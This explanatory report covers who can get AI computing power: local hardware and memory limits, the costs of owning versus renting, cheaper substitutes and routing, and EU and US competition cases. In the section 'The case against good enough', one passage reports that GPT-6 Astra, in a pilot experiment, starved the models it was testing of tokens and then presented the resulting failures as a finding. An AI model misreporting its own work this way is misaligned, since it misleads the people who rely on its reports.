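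Suppose one developer buys 10% of the new computing power this year, and its purchases grow fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Its share rises to 16% next year, 41% after three years and 66% after four. The amount left for everyone else grows 2.3-fold in the first year, but only 1.5-fold in the fourth. The developer's own customers might get many more tokens if it uses the chips to serve them rather than to train its next model.

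## What can people run on hardware they own?

People who own a suitable computer can run an open-weight model on it without competing for chips in a data centre. The main constraint is memory, because a model that doesn't fit runs very slowly or not at all.

### Does the model fit?

A rough estimate takes one multiplication and one addition:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

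Working memory holds the key-value cache, which grows with the conversation, and a couple of gigabytes of supporting software. Epoch AI assumes that a model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs 0.54 bytes for each one.

A phone can hold a model of about 4 billion parameters, which takes 2.2 GB at that rate. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory, which the model must share with the operating system and other apps. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, ran Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on this phone. The model took 37 seconds per question and got 38% right. On a desktop Mac, it took 3.5 seconds and got 44.5% right. The phone used less than half as much energy per question, about 350 joules compared with 840.

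AI models that run on phones are improving. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 23 months earlier. Tunguz expects people to be able to run today's frontier models on their phones before they next replace them. This extrapolation is bold because the comparison rests on benchmarks such as short programming exercises and school mathematics, which small models learn more easily than long agent tasks.

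Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, can run on a single graphics card. It has roughly 30 billion parameters and needs a card with 24 GB of memory, according to Notebookcheck. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 16 GB. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes two design choices that keep the cache small. Three of every four layers store results for only the latest 2,048 tokens, and the 32 attention heads in each layer share two sets of stored results instead of keeping one each. If each set holds 128 numbers of two bytes, a common choice, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes about 1.4 GB. Without these design choices, it would take 85 GB. With another 2 GB for software, the total is about 20 GB, which fits on the card.

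Epoch AI's estimate from August 2025 assumed a much larger cache, 7 GB for only 8,000 tokens. On that assumption, Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090 can hold a model of up to about 27 billion parameters, and the 32 GB RTX 5090 one of up to about 40 billion. If a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens, its cache grows to 16 GB, and the limit on the RTX 4090 drops to about 11 billion parameters. Shrinking the cache can therefore help an owner as much as getting a card with more memory.

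Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Its original 16-bit weights take up more than 1,600 GB. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) puts the 4-bit version at about 493 GB, or 0.6 bytes per parameter. The largest Mac Studio, Apple's compact desktop computer, has 512 GB of memory, so the 4-bit weights would leave too little free to run the model. Two have 1,024 GB in total, so Meta can fairly claim that the model runs on a pair.

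In Apple's tests of other models with about 65,000 tokens of text, Qwen 3.8 needed 68 GB of memory for 54 GB of weights, and Mistral Medium 3.5 needed 158 GB for 128 GB. These results suggest that adding about a quarter to the size of the weights is a reasonable allowance for conversations of that length.

### Prices and speeds

A Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory costs over $11,000, according to *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (Voorhees, 2026). In October, Apple planned to release the 512 GB version at the end of the year but hadn't announced a price. Muse Spark Open needs two of the 512 GB machines, which would cost about $44,000 in total at the same price per gigabyte. The RTX 5090 graphics card alone cost under $2,500 in August 2025.

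Home users publish how fast models run on their hardware. RigBase collects these results, including *Apple M5 Max 48GB (40c, oMLX oQ4e + Lightning MTP)* (2026). It checks the numbers against the original posts but doesn't repeat the tests.

| Hardware | Model | Memory used | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max, 48 GB | Ornith 1.5, 35 billion parameters, 4-bit | 25 GB | 177 | RigBase |
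| Mac Studio M5 Ultra, 256 GB | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, 6-bit, 128,000 tokens of text | 156 GB | 97 | RigBase |
| Mac Studio M5 Ultra, 256 GB | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2-bit | 194 GB | 114 (short text) to 28 (195,000 tokens) | RigBase |
| Four Mac Studios, M5 Ultra | Muse Spark Open, 4-bit | over 493 GB | 36 | Apple |

These speeds are high enough for one person to read along. Viticci (2026) used the 256 GB machine for a few days and, in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, called it ideal for running personal agents. But DeepSeek's model fits only because each weight has four possible values, which probably makes its answers worse than those of the version that hosts sell.

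People who can afford several machines can run larger models. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* describes four older Macs running Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 25 tokens a second. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 817 GB even after heavy compression, according to the software company MindStudio. MindStudio describes a demonstration that used four 512 GB Macs. The method used to split the model across them works only when the number of machines is a power of two, so someone who needs three has to buy four.

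### How far behind the frontier?

According to Mozilla, the best model that fitted on one server in September 2026 scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fitted on one graphics card scored 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the leader. Most of the single-card gap therefore comes from the card's limited memory, not from developers keeping their best weights private.

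In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on one gaming card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' index, about 7.4 on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch warned that the lag may be longer in real use, since developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

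Epoch AI has since updated its estimates for open-weight models in general but not for those that fit on a gaming card. The 2025 range is still the best available for chat and short questions. It is probably too optimistic for agents, whose long conversations need large caches.

### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied how much everyday AI use could move to people's own machines. They tested more than 20 models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on about a million questions. Half of the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. They divided each model's accuracy by the power it drew to get a measure they call intelligence per watt.

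The best local model of 2023 answered 23.2% of the questions successfully. In 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, running on an Apple M4 Max, answered 71.3%. Accuracy roughly tripled while power fell from about 290 watts to 170 watts, so intelligence per watt (accuracy divided by power) rose 5.3-fold.

The paper's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but it counts a question as answered if any of the local models got it right, so a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. The 71.3% also needs some caution, because success on the chat questions meant that another AI model judged the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a strong open-weight model but not the best closed one. gpt-oss-120B has 120 billion parameters in total, so it needs far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. On graduate-level questions it scored 51.5%, compared with 66.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

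The study's newest models date from October 2025. Local hardware has improved since then. Apple's M5 Ultra generates text about 1.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra and starts answering up to 4.6 times sooner. Compact models such as Muse Glimmer have also appeared. But frontier models have improved too, and people now give them long agent tasks, whereas the study's main results cover single questions. The 71.3% figure is good evidence that much everyday chat can run locally, but it can't be used as an estimate for all current AI work.

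### When does owning cost more than renting?

A data centre serves many users at once, while a personal machine usually serves one person and otherwise sits idle. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that an Nvidia B200 serving one user at a time gave 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as an Apple M4 Max running the same small model. Running 64 requests together raised the B200's efficiency almost 12-fold. Combining these results, the shared B200 would give about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max.

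Idle time also raises the hardware cost per token. Suppose someone buys the $11,000 Mac Studio, keeps it for three years and runs Qwen3.8 Flash-Next at 96.5 tokens a second. The machine draws about 300 watts, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 13 cents per million tokens. If the machine runs day and night, it produces 9.1 billion tokens in three years, at a total cost of $1.33 per million. If it runs one hour a day, the total cost is about $29 per million.

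Owning becomes cheaper once the number of tokens, in millions, exceeds

hardware price / (hosted price per million − electricity per million)

The result depends heavily on what a host would charge for output of similar quality:

| Hosted price per million output tokens | Use needed to break even over three years |
|---|---|
| $1 | Impossible (33 hours a day) |
| $2 | 15.5 hours a day |
| $4.50 | 6.6 hours a day |
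| $10 | 2.9 hours a day |

These figures assume that the hosted price stays the same. At $4.50, a user who breaks even generates about 2.5 billion tokens and spends $11,300 whether they buy or rent. If the hosted price falls fivefold each year, which is the low end of the main estimates, renting costs that user only about $4,700.

The example leaves out hosts' charges for input tokens, which make owning hardware more worthwhile. An agent may read 200 times as much text as it writes. Hosts usually give large discounts on text the model has already processed, but someone who runs agents all day could still break even much sooner than the table suggests.

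Sharing one machine among a small company's employees also helps, because the machine stays busier and can process some requests together. For someone who already owns a gaming computer or a recent phone, the only extra cost is electricity, so even occasional use can be cheaper than a subscription.

### What owners get in return

A clinic that runs a model on its own computer to summarise patient records doesn't have to send the records to another company. If the model works as an agent, though, its web searches still go to outside services and can reveal private information.

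A local model also works without an internet connection, when a better model in a data centre can't be reached. Mozilla's report mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model on their phone, with no signal.

The other advantage is that no provider can ration or withdraw the model. The owner takes on different risks instead, such as a broken machine or a software security flaw that nobody in the household or company knows how to fix.

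### Why developers struggle to deploy open models

Mozilla's finding that open models reach production less often than closed ones comes from a survey of 1,494 developers who add AI to their applications, which the research firm SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 51% of developers who use open models run them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. In a random sample of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points.

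The obstacles that developers named most often were:

- infrastructure or computing costs (27%)
- security, privacy or compliance (26%)
- maintenance and updates (24%)
- complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling (23%)
- lack of specialised support (22%)

SlashData argues that money and expertise don't explain the gap. Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% in small businesses to 73% in large enterprises, while the rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. If budgets were the problem, large companies should have done better with open models. Cost was the most common complaint, but developers who had given up on open models named it about as often as those who still used them. Those who had given up named operational problems more often, which supports the view that better tools would help.

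The gap may have other explanations. Anyone can download an open model, so more of its users may be experimenting with no plan to launch a product. Large companies may also prefer closed models because the supplier takes responsibility for security and support. SlashData doesn't separate developers who run open models on their own machines from those who pay a host to run them, so the gap could be larger for people who own their hardware. Mozilla, which paid for part of this research, campaigns for open-source AI.

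### What would make local models more useful

Cheaper memory would make the most difference, since limited memory accounts for most of the gap between what a single card can run and the frontier. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the largest memory available on local hardware grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025. However, a complete Mac Studio costs more than $40 per gigabyte of memory, so a household can afford a machine for a 30-billion-parameter model but rarely one for Muse Spark Open. Data centres also compete for memory chips, which could keep prices high.

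Compact models also have to keep improving. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, models that fit on a gaming graphics card gained 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for frontier models. That progress depends on companies that can train a large model and are willing to publish a small one. Meta, for example, distilled Muse Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark.

Deployment tools are getting easier to use. Creative Strategies connected its four Macs with Exo, free software that finds the other machines and divides the model between them. A change to Apple's operating system then raised the cluster's speed from 5 tokens a second to 25 on the same hardware. Companies also need reliable updates, security checks and someone to call when the system fails. If these services improve, the production rate for open models should start to rise with company size, as it already does for closed ones.

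## When can something cheaper replace the frontier model?

People who can't afford the best model, or can't get enough of it, may be able to get the same work done another way. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, and the choice between them depends on how much of one it takes to replace the other. A translation agency might produce the same finished page with a frontier model alone, or with a weaker model and ten minutes of an editor's time. The weaker model costs less overall if those ten minutes cost less than the difference in price between the models. If its drafts need an hour of editing, it probably doesn't. For some work, such as a hard mathematical proof, no amount of editing will fix a weak attempt.

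### Cost per success

Suppose a cheap model costs 10 cents a try and succeeds 70% of the time, while an expensive one costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time. A program checks each result for 1 cent and never makes a mistake, and the user keeps trying until a result passes. If each try succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p tries on average, so

cost per success = (cost of a try + cost of a check) / p

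A success costs an average of 16 cents with the cheap model ($0.11/0.7) and $1.12 with the expensive one ($1.01/0.9). With two tries, the cheap model succeeds at least once 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²), compared with 90% for one try with the expensive model.

The expensive model costs less per success when results are expensive to check. If someone paid $60 an hour needs 20 minutes to check each result, a success costs $28.71 with the cheap model and $23.33 with the expensive one, because the person has to check more failed results from the cheap model. The two models cost the same per success when a check costs $3.05, or about three minutes of the person's time.

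A check that misses mistakes also adds more to the cost of using the cheap model than the expensive one. If the 1-cent program accepts a tenth of all wrong results, about 4.1% of the results it accepts from the cheap model are wrong, compared with 1.1% from the expensive one. If each undetected mistake does $50 of damage, the total cost per accepted result is $2.21 with the cheap model and $1.66 with the expensive one.

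Trying again helps only if the model can solve a task it has just failed. Suppose the cheap model always solves 60% of tasks, solves another 20% half the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 70%, but a second try raises it only to 75%, and no number of tries gets it past 80%. The user would then do better to send the failures to the expensive model. One cheap try costs 11 cents per task, and passing on the 30% that fail adds an average of 30 cents. If this brings the overall success rate to 90%, each success costs 46 cents, less than half the cost of using the expensive model for everything.

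*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates how well models could do on benchmarks with repeated attempts if a free and perfect judge picked the right answers. One attempt cut the error rate by 66% compared with the best single model, and ten attempts cut it by 82%. If the best model got 20% of questions wrong, these reductions would leave 6.8% and 3.6%. If errors were independent, ten attempts would eliminate almost all of them, so most of the remaining errors must be on questions that models keep getting wrong or that have faulty answer keys.

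A weaker model can also reason for longer on a single try, but the extra tokens can cost more than the better model would. On FrontierMath, for example, o4-mini cost more than GPT-5.2 for the same score.

### Mid-tier models and ordinary software

The simplest substitute is the next model down in the same company's range. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that for most purposes Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5, whose output tokens cost half as much, and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one experienced user's judgement, not a measurement, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis take a similar view. They write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks. Their benchmark for frontier models leaves out whole industries,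 such as government and real estate, to focus on work where the best models matter most.

Some tasks don't need a language model. Ordinary software that adds up expense claims, for example, gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations first decide exactly what a system has to do, then whether it needs AI, and only then choose the smallest model that is good enough.

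A frontier model can write the software that replaces it. Suppose a company wants the dates from a million invoices in a few standard layouts. If a model reads each invoice for 1 cent, the job costs $10,000. A coding agent might use $50 worth of tokens to write and test a program that extracts the dates. A model would then need to read only the invoices the program can't handle. For a task like this, a few hours of frontier access could be enough.

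### Training a model for one task

Researchers at Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, trained an open-weight model to filter financial documents. They describe the work in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Thinking Machines, June 2026). Its six tasks included deciding whether an article would matter to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signalled the direction of interest rates, and where the boilerplate in an email began.

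Frontier models got about half the answers right when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s. The best model scored 78.2%, just below the 80% that investors wanted before they would trust a system in their daily work. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT 5.5.

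The researchers started with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which got 44.8% right. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that matched human labels, raised this to 73.5%, and a refined version of the method reached 84.7%. The finished model made 30% fewer mistakes than GPT 5.5 and cost about a fourteenth as much per task.

Good labels were hard to get, and many of those Bridgewater first bought from non-experts were wrong. The researchers trained a model on these labels and then had it answer the same questions. Experts reviewed only the cases where the model's answer differed from the label, and decided which was right. For the final test, the researchers used documents they had kept out of training. Removing any one of the training method's three main components lowered accuracy to below 75%, which is worse than GPT 5.5.

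The saving applies only to running the model, and the firm must still pay for labels, training and engineers. Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) describes high-quality answers for this kind of training as labour-intensive and expensive to produce. Suppose the whole project cost $200,000 and GPT 5.5 costs 2 cents per document. The trained model would save 1.86 cents per document, so the firm would have to process almost 11 million documents to break even. A large fund might process that many, but a small investment adviser wouldn't. If mistakes are costly, higher accuracy could justify the project after fewer documents.

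Thinking Machines has a financial interest in the result. Fortune reports that the company makes its money from Tinker, the tool the researchers used for training, and that Bridgewater is a customer. Bridgewater also cleared only some of the tasks for publication, although the firm reports similar results on others.

Thomson Reuters claims more broadly that many kinds of institution can reach frontier performance by training open-weight models further. Bridgewater's experiment supports this for narrow tasks where the answer is a label or a position in a document. It is not evidence that the same model would write a good investment analysis.

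### Sending easy requests to a cheaper model

A router is software that chooses a model for each request. It can predict from the request whether a cheap model will be good enough, or try the cheap model first and send its failures to the frontier model. If it sends 70% of requests to a model that costs a tenth as much, the bill falls by 63%. Even if the cheap model were free, the bill would fall by only 70%, so the share of easy requests limits the saving.

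*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) collects results from earlier routers:

| Router | Saving | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid LLM | 40% of requests go to the smaller model | None with two similar models, 2.9% with a less similar pair |
| RouteLLM | About 3.7-fold on a conversation test, less on mathematics and general knowledge | About 5% of GPT-4's score on conversation, 13% on mathematics |
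| BEST-Route, which also chooses how many tries to make | Up to 60% | 0.8% on familiar kinds of question, 1.6% on unfamiliar ones |

These figures aren't comparable across routers, because each team chose its own models, tests and balance between cost and quality. But Hybrid LLM's results suggest that routing is safest when the cheaper model is nearly as good as the expensive one.

Routers could do much better in principle. *The Capability Frontier* estimates that a perfect router, which always picked the right model for each question, could match the best single model at 85% lower cost. If it ignored cost, it could make 54% fewer errors than that model. A real router has to predict which model is right, so it will save less.

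Most of this evidence comes from single questions and older models, and agents are harder to route. When an agent switches models partway through a task, the new model can't use the old one's cache, so it has to process all the earlier text again. The median coding request in Quilici and colleagues' tests had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. If GPT-6.2 Astra has already processed all of that input, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price to reuse it, the next step costs about 9 cents with Astra and 18 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol, even though Sol's list price is a quarter of Astra's. A router for agents therefore does better to choose a model at the start of a task, or to switch only when the cheaper model will do many more steps.

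### A person with a weaker model

When a person corrects the model's work, the best choice of model depends on that person's wage. Suppose a weak model drafts a report for $2, and the draft needs 90 minutes of correction. A frontier model's draft costs $20 and needs an hour. For someone who earns $60 an hour, the finished report costs $92 with the weak model and $80 with the frontier model. For someone who earns $10 an hour, it costs $17 with the weak model and $30 with the frontier model. The two options cost the same at $36 an hour.

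Weaker models are better substitutes where skilled labour is cheap, because paying someone to correct the output costs less. These are often also the places where frontier prices are hardest to afford. But the person must be able to recognise the model's mistakes. A nurse can correct a badly worded patient leaflet but may not notice an error in a statistical analysis.

### What users do when prices and models change

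Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked at daily usage on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous Sonnet dropped, but use of rivals such as DeepSeek and GPT-4o did not obviously change. When Google released the cheap, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, its usage grew quickly with no obvious drop in the use of any comparable model, so it seems to have attracted new work rather than replaced other models. Fradkin also found that popular coding and chat apps each used a mix of models.

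Individual firms concentrate their usage more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. More than half of Azure's business customers used only one model in any given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms with several models are experimenting rather than matching each task to a model. This suggests that a16z's finding that 81% of large companies were testing or using three or more model families is weaker evidence of easy substitution than it first appears. However, the Azure data end in June 2025 and mostly cover usage of OpenAI models.

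OpenRouter's customers use weaker models for much of their work. In late 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7 on Artificial Analysis' index, but at least 90% of all tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower. The models customers used for programming averaged 0.51, while those they used for translation averaged 0.32.

Price affects these choices less than one might expect. At the same benchmark score, open models cost about 90% less than closed ones, but they produced only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues also compared companies that host the same open model. Their estimate implies that a host that cut its price by 10% sold about 12% more tokens. That is a small gain, given that its competitors sell the same weights, and some of it may come from OpenRouter's software, which chooses hosts partly by price.

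Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much customers could save by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored higher. Switching would have saved OpenRouter's customers $104 million to $146 million in 2025. They then applied the typical rate of saving to Menlo Ventures' estimate of a $35.1 billion market, which gave savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other methods gave $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

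This estimate is better seen as an upper limit than as money users are wasting. Nagle acknowledges that it leaves out the cost of switching, according to MIT Sloan. It also assumes that benchmarks capture everything users care about, yet open models did much worse on Amazon's private tests than on a public one. And it extrapolates from the behaviour of OpenRouter's customers, who account for just under 1% of the market. Village found that closed models were the best buy at most budgets by October 2026, so many of the remaining savings may come from switching to a cheaper closed model.

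*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found a similar division. Users chose closed models for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of less valuable work, and even very large price differences did not move all demand to the cheaper models. But the balance can change quickly. By July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, measured by tokens rather than revenue, were all open-weight. In Nagle and Yue's data, open models produced about 20% of the tokens but earned less than 5% of the revenue.

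OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. Its customers are mostly app developers, often at start-ups, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent usage in Demirer and colleagues' data. The figures exclude ChatGPT users, companies that buy directly from a provider and people who run models on their own machines.

### The case against "good enough"

A cheaper model with the same benchmark score may still do worse work. Epoch AI tests models on its staff's own tasks, such as designing charts and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October.

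Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra again scored 65% the next month, while Fable 5.2 scored 82%. The two models nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a buyer who relied on the index would have expected similar work from both. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, so a person would have to correct the work of either leader. Astra missed 35% of the requirements and Fable 18%, so Astra would leave about twice as many points to fix.

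Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a reader who saw only the report might have believed it.

Other tests rank the models differently. Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks from 11 fields, though they found it weak at software engineering. One possible explanation, from Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, is that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. An overall score can also hide differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but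 not on software engineering*.

Once a frontier model does a task well, cheaper models may later be able to do it too. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If the price of older capabilities keeps falling, a cheaper model should soon be able to do the same.

A cheaper model is a poor substitute when the reward depends on beating someone else. Suppose two trading firms look for the same pricing errors, each worth $10,000 to whoever finds it first. With equally good models, each firm earns $5,000 per error on average. If one switches to a cheaper model and comes first only 10% of the time, its average falls to $1,000. It would have to save more than $4,000 per error in model costs to come out ahead. Running the cheaper model more times may not help, since the rival can run its own model more times too.

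Firms that compete need the best model for a task, but that isn't always the most expensive one. Bridgewater, which competes with other investors, chose a cheaper model for filtering documents because it was more accurate at that task than any frontier model the firm had tested.

### Conditions for a good substitute

Cheaper substitutes work best when the task stays the same, the output is easy to check and the work doesn't require the best model. The task needs to stay the same because a firm that trains a model or writes a program pays most of the cost in advance. If Bridgewater's investors changed their minds about which news mattered, the firm would need new labels and would have to retrain its model, whereas a user of a general model could often just change the instructions.

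Few tasks meet all three conditions completely, so the sensible choice varies:

| Work | Stable task? | Cheap to check? | Best model needed? | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading standard invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary software, with a small model for exceptions |
| Fixing code that has good tests | Partly | Yes | Rarely | A cheap model first, then a frontier model for failures |
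| Filtering large numbers of similar documents | Usually | By checking a sample | Rarely | A model trained for the task |
| Planning new research | No | No | Sometimes | A frontier model and an expert |
| Finding software flaws before an attacker does | No | Often | Yes | The best model available |

Before switching, a firm can test both models on its own work, but it needs enough examples. If it tested each model on a separate random sample, it would need about 270 documents per model to distinguish a gap as large as the one between Bridgewater's model and GPT 5.5 from chance. A small business that tests ten documents will find out if the cheaper model is terrible, but not if it is slightly worse.

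## Can law and public provision widen access?

Governments can widen access where cheaper substitutes don't. They can order a company to open its service to people it has shut out, fund computing for people who can't afford even a cheap substitute, and bargain for a reliable supply. These measures work when the obstacle is a company's conduct or a lack of money, someone has the chips to serve the extra users, and a court or regulator can enforce the promised access. Other government rules narrow access, at least for some users.

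### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The owner of a popular app can decide which AI models its users come across. Ribera (2026), the EU's competition commissioner, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that until January 2026 people could talk to outside assistants on WhatsApp, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had introduced terms that left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on the app.

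Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta on 24 December to suspend the new terms while it investigated (*A576*, 2025). It acted under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. Such investigations can take years, so regulators may impose interim measures if they see an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm.

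Meta let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp on 4 March 2026, but for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) calls this fee equivalent, in practice, to the earlier ban. For example, if an assistant earned 50 cents a month from each user and sent each one 100 replies in that time, a fee of one cent per reply would cost twice what it earned.

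On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover and daily penalties. Italy closed its own case because the Commission had extended the European one to Italian territory, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reports. The Commission's order lasts until it decides the main case, for at most three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

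Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The order may not survive. The Commission has issued such an order only twice under the current rules, and Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* cites a 2001 case in which the court suspended similar measures.

Meta also objects that the order gives large rivals a paid product for free, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). That complaint is fair for OpenAI, which could afford a fee and has its own popular app, but weaker for a start-up like Luzia, which may have no other cheap way to reach people. The order helps both companies reach users, but they still have to pay for the computing behind every answer.

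The case was quick for competition law, but the Commission's order still came almost eight months after Meta's new terms. By comparison, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after about three months.

### Google's search data

Chatbots search the web to answer questions about recent events, and search engines improve by learning which results people click. Google has far more of this click data than its rivals. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to share some of it with other search engines on fair terms.

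Google began selling a dataset of search queries in March 2024, but almost nobody bought it. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, explains why. To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed over 90% of distinct queries, including the rare ones that small search engines most need help with. The remaining data was on average four and a half months old when buyers received it.

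On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must provide instead. Rivals, now including AI chatbots, get daily records with more precise locations for up to five years. Google must base the price on what sharing the data costs it, not on what the data is worth. The Commission neither found that Google had broken the law nor fined it. The same month it ordered Google to open 11 features of its Android phone software, according to The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026).

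*Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026) reports that Google appealed in September and asked the court to suspend the order. Unless the court agrees, licences will start in January 2027. Enforcement could still be difficult because the price is based on Google's costs, which buyers can't verify. Buyers must pass external audits, but nobody outside Google audits its figures for those costs or for how much data its privacy filter removes. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the search engine DuckDuckGo raised this problem.

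The American case against Google has taken longer. The Justice Department sued in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. A year later he let Google keep its Chrome browser but ordered it to share data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results. The campaign group Public Knowledge (2026) told the court that these remedies matter for competition in AI as well as search.

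MLex (2026) reported that in May 2026 Mehta refused to pause the order during Google's appeal, but only because the sharing was still months away. Google can ask again, since the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* quotes Mehta as writing that the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of eligible rivals were "far from established". The government is appealing too, because it wants a stronger remedy. The appeals court hadn't yet scheduled a hearing when it received the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October.

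Both cases could help small companies build better assistants, which would give users more choice. Neither has a measured effect on access so far. They also concern only one part of a chatbot, and a company that gets the search data still has to build or rent a model.

### Duties to let customers leave

Other laws make it easier to switch suppliers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move their data and software to a competitor. From 12 January 2027, the companies may no longer charge for the move.

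This affects continuity of service as well as price, because a customer who can leave is less exposed if a supplier raises prices or withdraws a service. But fees are only part of the cost of leaving. The company in the earlier switching example had to spend $50,000 rewriting and testing its software. If moving its data cost another $5,000, abolishing that fee would lower the total by only about 9%. A shared standard for how software connects to models would save more if instructions and tools written for one provider's models then worked unchanged with another's.

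### Should AI companies have to serve everyone?

A stronger measure would treat frontier AI like electricity or telephone service by requiring companies to serve every customer on fair terms. The argument is that some firms may soon be unable to compete without a frontier model, while the few companies that sell one also compete with their customers. When Anthropic launched its own product for lawyers, the legal software company Spellbook could turn to OpenAI, but a firm with no good alternative would have to accept whatever its supplier decided.

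The main objection is that a duty to serve doesn't create computing power. In the earlier example of two companies, buyers wanted 900 tasks a day at $2, but the companies had chips for only 400. If a regulator set the price at $2 and required both companies to accept every customer, 500 tasks would still go undone, and the companies would have to ration access by queue or quota.

A low price would also remove the reason to add capacity. Each extra task costs $2 to run, so a company earns $10 towards new chips at the market price of $12 but nothing if the price is $2. Electricity regulators deal with this by setting prices that cover investment plus a reasonable profit. Such prices are easier to set for a power station that runs for decades than for a model that its developer replaces within months and that came from research that might have failed.

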